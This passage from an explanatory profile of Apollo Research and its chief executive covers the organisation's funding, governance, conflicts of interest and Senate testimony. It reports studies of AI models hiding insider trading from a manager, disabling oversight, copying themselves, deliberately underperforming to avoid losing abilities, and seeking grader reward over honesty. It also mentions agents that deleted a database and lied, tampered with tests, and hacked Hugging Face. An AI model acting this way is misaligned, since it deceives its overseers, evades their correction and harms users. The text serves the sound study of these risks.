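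The loss matters because the founders had argued that behavioural tests would eventually stop working. Apollo can still use other people's interpretability tools and ask AI companies for more access to their models and records, but both options make it depend more on outsiders than the 2023 plan did.

At least three of the eight people named in the original announcement still work at Apollo Research. *About Apollo* lists Hobbhahn as chief executive, Akin as chief operating officer and Scheurer as a member of the technical staff. Alexander Meinke now heads research and Charlotte Stix heads governance.

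### From charity project to company

At first Apollo had no legal entity of its own and was legally part of Rethink Priorities, an established research charity that acted as its fiscal sponsor. Hobbhahn planned to leave this arrangement after 6 to 12 months, but leaving took more than two and a half years.

In May 2023, he hadn't decided what would replace it. Possibilities included an ordinary non-profit and a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. The choice would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and whether Apollo could find a product that made money and improved safety. He mentioned selling audits and interpretability tools, but warned that trying to maximise profits from them "introduces obvious perverse incentives". He wrote that, ideally, donors or governments would pay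 for everything.

In the Manifund request that summer, Apollo said it intended to become a PBC within a year. Instead, the Apollo Research AI Foundation gained non-profit status in the United States in late 2024, and Apollo expected to leave its fiscal sponsor early in 2025. On 20 January 2026, Apollo announced in *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC* (Apollo Research, 2026) that it was leaving the sponsor to become a company after all.

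Apollo gave three connected reasons. Demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and it doubted that a non-profit could keep up. It thought safety work in general needed to be much larger, which would be easier with investors. It also expected AI safety to become a big market as AI spread through the economy, and wanted to help shape that market. Apollo didn't list a shortage of donations, although the two 2024 reports suggest that it played a part.

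The investment firm 50Y led the first funding round, and the other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo didn't disclose the amount. The new company paid the non-profit for the intellectual property it took over, at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Without this payment, investors would have received for free what donors had paid to create. The non-profit will spend its remaining money on its original mission, for instance by supporting other work on evaluations, though Apollo hadn't yet settled the details as of January.

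To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats at the time, so there was one mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his AI forecasts. He had been an official adviser to Apollo since at least April 2024, which makes him well informed but less of an outsider than "independent" suggests. Mission directors will hold a third of the seats on a board of three or six, and Apollo described no veto for them, so the other directors could presumably outvote them. Apollo said it was working on further safeguards.

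The company set up a separate product team, whose tool, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents and can block their actions. Donors still pay for part of the governance work and some of the research. Apollo opened an office in San Francisco and planned to open another in Washington in June 2026. The San Francisco office had three people in May 2026, with a goal of more than ten by the end of the year. The May update gives no figure for total staff.

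### Can it judge the companies that pay it?

Apollo's customers are also the companies whose models it evaluates. Besides OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it was starting to work with Amazon and Microsoft in late 2024. Few other developers are that large, so losing one customer would hurt Apollo. Each company also controls access to its own models, so an evaluator that embarrasses a company too much can lose research material as well as income. Becoming a PBC adds investors who expect a return. Apollo also wants to sell Watcher first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, some of which may be companies it evaluates.

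Apollo's closest reply to this objection is the conflict-of-interest policy it published in November 2025, two months before the PBC announcement. It argues that evaluation should grow into a proper industry in which evaluators receive fair pay, and so it generally asks the companies it works for to pay the market rate. Apollo Research sets itself four limits:

- It refuses work if the payment depends on the result.
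- It takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, apart from the contracts themselves.
- Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

These rules deal well with cruder problems, such as a company paying for a good result or buying a stake in its own evaluator. They do much less about Apollo's wish to be hired again, which exists even when nobody offers a bribe. Apollo also wrote the rules and enforces them itself.

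A project with OpenAI provides some evidence of how Apollo behaves under this pressure. On 16 November 2026, Apollo announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the methods used to align or control them. OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo considered essential.

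The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomed the project and considered Apollo a credible choice, but argued that the access fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators in September.

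According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo itself said that the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible evaluation of this type, and Meinke complained that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at another group, Nightingale, warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite result.

So dependence on OpenAI hasn't kept Apollo quiet, at least about access. But Apollo did accept terms it considered inadequate, as one would expect of an evaluator that needs the company's permission to work. Criticising the terms is also easier than publishing a damaging finding about a customer's model. Apollo has promised two public reports from the project. One will cover what OpenAI's training rewards models for, and the other will cover testing, internal use and whether anyone would notice a model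 working against its developers.

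## What research has he done at Apollo, and what is his role now?

Apollo's basic method is to put a language model in a situation where deceiving people would help it and record what it does. Hobbhahn has directed this work as chief executive, and according to MATS he also leads the evals team. Whole teams carry out the studies, though, and his name isn't on the main 2026 study.

### The trading demonstration

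For the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Apollo had a language model manage a simulated stock portfolio. The model received an email from a manager, who wrote that the company was doing badly and needed a better next quarter. Another employee passed on an insider tip about a trade that was likely to be very profitable. Afterwards, the model had to report to the manager on what it had done. As Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, describe the outcome, the model sometimes concealed the tip, after writing in its chain of thought that it couldn't admit to having used it. (A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.)

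Nobody had told the model to lie, but the researchers had supplied both the pressure and the temptation, and they had tested only one scenario. They acknowledged this, called the result an "existence proof", and drew no conclusions about how often models would lie like this in practice. Apollo Research says the BBC and Bloomberg also covered its work from that year.

In January 2024, Hobbhahn argued that evaluation had to become a science. The trading demonstration helps explain why, since it could show that a behaviour was possible but not how likely it was, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to release a model.

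### In-context scheming

Apollo published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming* in December 2024. "In-context" means that the text given to the model during the test contains both its goal and the information that its developers want something else. Five of the six models Apollo tested were capable of this kind of scheming: OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

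In a typical test, the researchers gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it that nothing else mattered. The model then came across information that its developers had a conflicting goal. It also had a chance to do something unethical, such as disabling an oversight mechanism, and models sometimes did so. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, the tests of o1 also covered attempts to copy itself elsewhere, manipulation of data, and denials when later asked about its behaviour. In its summary of the paper, Apollo qualifies this finding by saying that the models schemed "when strongly nudged to pursue a goal".

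The results of the tests for sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose, are harder to explain by the models' instructions. In one version, the researchers gave the models no goal. During the test, the models learned that their developers would remove their mathematical ability if they did too well. They often then got some easy questions wrong deliberately, and wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to keep the ability.

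Hobbhahn chose this example when he discussed the paper on the podcast of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours in September 2025. He thought ordinary training had given the models preferences of their own, but he didn't consider these coherent enough to call goals. He also didn't think a model of that time would plan very strategically to get itself deployed.

### Training models not to scheme

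In its next large study, Apollo worked with OpenAI to try to remove the behaviour. OpenAI led most of the model training, while Apollo led the evaluations and analysis and built training environments. During the project, Apollo also had limited access to the private chains of thought of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the teams measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They wrote a short set of rules for the models. The first forbids covert actions and strategic deception, and others require a model to report violations and to refuse a task it can't do honestly. The teams then trained the models to read these rules and reason about them before acting. They hoped that a model that reasons from a principle would apply it in new situations, whereas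 one that was only penalized for cheating might learn to hide it better.

They tested this on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which other researchers had built separately from the training material. The rate of covert actions fell roughly 30-fold, from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini, though a few serious failures remained.

The training had a smaller effect in a second check, which used OpenAI's set of conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT. In these, a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it hasn't. Deception fell by a little more than half, from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. The two checks used different methods, so their figures aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI doesn't fully understand why the drop was smaller.

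One possible reason is that the models had become better at recognising tests. When the researchers removed reasoning about being tested from the models' chains of thought, the models took more covert actions, and when they added such reasoning, the models took fewer. Both the anti-scheming training and ordinary training for ability made models more aware of tests. Some of the 30-fold drop may therefore come from models behaving well because they suspected they were being watched. The effect in real use is probably smaller, though the study doesn't show by how much.

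### Are the tests too contrived?

Summerfield and his eleven co-authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, which was an early customer of Apollo's. They compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, many people took it as evidence of real language. The ape research lost support after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim.

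Summerfield and colleagues don't deny that models might scheme, and they think the risk deserves better methods. They make four criticisms of the field, using Apollo's papers among their examples:

- Researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes, and other people then cite preliminary findings as firm ones.
- Many studies have no hypothesis and no proper control condition.
- Nobody has a clear theory of what would count as evidence of scheming.
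- Researchers use words such as "understand" and "pretend" that the results don't justify.

The third criticism is the most serious for the December 2024 paper. If you tell a model to pursue one goal at all costs and then show it a second, conflicting goal, it may simply waver between two instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest running the same test with desserts. A model told to recommend dessert A that then learns dessert B is better will probably waver too, and nobody would think this a danger to humanity. They also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one.

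In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Hobbhahn agreed that nobody had yet seen the very strong forms of scheming, because models weren't capable enough, and he presented the early results as proof that the behaviour can occur. He distinguished honest mistakes from deception, in which a model tries to convince the user of something it knows is false. As evidence from outside the laboratory, he mentioned a Replit coding agent that deleted a user's database and then lied about it, and models that tamper with the tests meant to check their code. These cases show that the problem isn't confined to invented scenarios, but they are anecdotes, and Hobbhahn said they weren't quite scheming.

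The sandbagging tests are a better answer. In a version where the model had a goal, the researchers included a control by comparing scores with and without a warning that doing well would prevent deployment. In the version with no goal, it is much less plausible that the model was just following orders. In the work with OpenAI, researchers went further by using many environments, comparing rates before and after training, and editing the chain of thought to test a cause directly. The criticism about language still stands. Hobbhahn talks freely about what models "want" based on their chains of thought, which may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

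### A science of scheming

By 2026, Apollo also saw its own tests as limited because they could only describe existing models. Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (January 2026) proposed finding out which causes of scheming would weaken and which would get stronger as developers train larger models. In May, Apollo announced that this work had become its first priority, ahead of evaluations. The two main questions are whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail.

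Hobbhahn had already explained in the podcast why he expects the problem to grow. Companies want models that can work for days or weeks, because such models are worth much more. If a developer trains one to find a cure for cancer, money, computing power and access to laboratories would help with that task and many others, so training will keep rewarding the model for getting them. A loose preference for these resources could become a goal. Other people want the same resources, and a model that understands its situation may work out that the easiest way to get them is to hide what it is doing. Earlier systems that learned to play Atari games couldn't reason about their own training, however much computing power they had, but language models can. This is a forecast, and several of its steps could fail. Hobbhahn noted that an AI with different goals might also trade openly with people. Still,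 researchers can test whether longer training has this effect, which makes it the kind of theory that Summerfield and colleagues found missing.

Apollo didn't stop testing current models, and it regularly contributes to system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models. A selection from Apollo Research's list of findings shows how mixed the results have been:

| Date | Model | Apollo's finding |
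|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (early version) | More strategic deception than in any other frontier model Apollo had studied |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (test version) | Sandbagging and strong awareness of tests |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo declined to give a formal assessment |
| May 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark | The highest rate of test awareness so far |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models used for comparison |

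A reassuring result is worth less if the model knew that it was in a test.

### What the grader wants

The first major paper under the new agenda, from July 2026, deals with this difficulty. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automated grader scores the results. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it thinks the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, watching the model doesn't reveal which it has learned.

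In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believes. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour. The more a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about the grader, the more it seeks reward. They used training because a capable model might disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt or recognise the trick, although prompting would have been easier.

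The researchers applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points in a single training run, which included no safety training. In one task, a model could finish its work only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
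|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest most of the time if it thought honesty would be rewarded. On 14 coding tests, later versions also sided with the grader more, although the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the invented documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the effect changed little over training, so the models hadn't just become more responsive to whatever they had read.

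This design meets much of the criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* because it has a clear hypothesis and a matched control, and it doesn't depend on reading the chain of thought. The main limitation is that the o3 versions had no safety training, so the 87 per cent isn't an estimate for any product people used. The eight authors come from Apollo and OpenAI, and Hobbhahn isn't among them.

Reward-seeking may also be hard to remove. The standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson is to train it on more varied examples, including some where the right and wrong lessons lead to different behaviour. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward will score well on those examples too, so the training cannot penalise it.

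### Testifying in the Senate

Hobbhahn's public role has grown along with this research. The Foresight Institute notes that TIME put him on its 2025 TIME100 AI list, and he has become a regular advocate of testing models earlier. In an X post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), he wrote, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He argued that a smart misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests.

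This argument gained weight in July 2026, when several hundred OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 30 September, Hobbhahn was one of five witnesses at a Senate homeland security subcommittee hearing about such attacks.

He told the senators that AI was improving faster than the means of checking it. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), he gives the example of asking Claude to speed up the code for training a small model. Claude made the code 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Meanwhile, the two main ways of detecting scheming were getting worse, because models increasingly recognised tests and their reasoning was becoming harder to read.

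Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people couldn't clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English the year before. Hobbhahn said people could train other models to translate, but called this "a very brittle solution".

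He made four recommendations, which LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, summarises:

- The law should require embedded evaluations, in which qualified independent researchers test models throughout development with the same access as employees.
- It should also require monitoring and controls that can prevent harm.
- Developers should keep models' chains of thought readable.
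- AI training should become more like other engineering sciences, so that people can predict when a model might go wrong.

The first two would also create business for Apollo, which sells evaluations and a monitoring tool. That gives Congress a reason to ask for other opinions, but it doesn't make the ideas bad, and Hobbhahn had wanted outside audits since he founded the organisation. The third may come late, given his own answer to Gallego.

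The main disagreement at the hearing was over whether the United States could restrain its AI companies without putting itself at a disadvantage. Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued that China wouldn't pause if America did, and the Democrat Gary Peters had a similar worry. Gallego doubted that a government as controlling as China's would let AI agents operate unchecked. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted to make companies liable for damage their agents cause. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes this as putting him at odds with much of his party.

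Daniel Kokotajlo, another witness, whom Apollo had appointed to its board as a mission director, agreed with Hobbhahn that detection was getting harder, but he went further. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he predicts that behaviour in evaluations will soon provide "almost no evidence" about how models will act in new situations. He wanted the government to slow the race, for example by having OpenAI and Anthropic cut the share of their computing power that goes into AI research from about half to 10 per cent. If he is right about evaluations, better access for evaluators won't be enough unless it also lets them study how training shapes a model, as Apollo now intends to do.

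As of December 2026, Hobbhahn is still Apollo's chief executive. Meinke heads the research, and Hobbhahn now probably contributes more by choosing what Apollo works on and arguing for access to the models than by running experiments.
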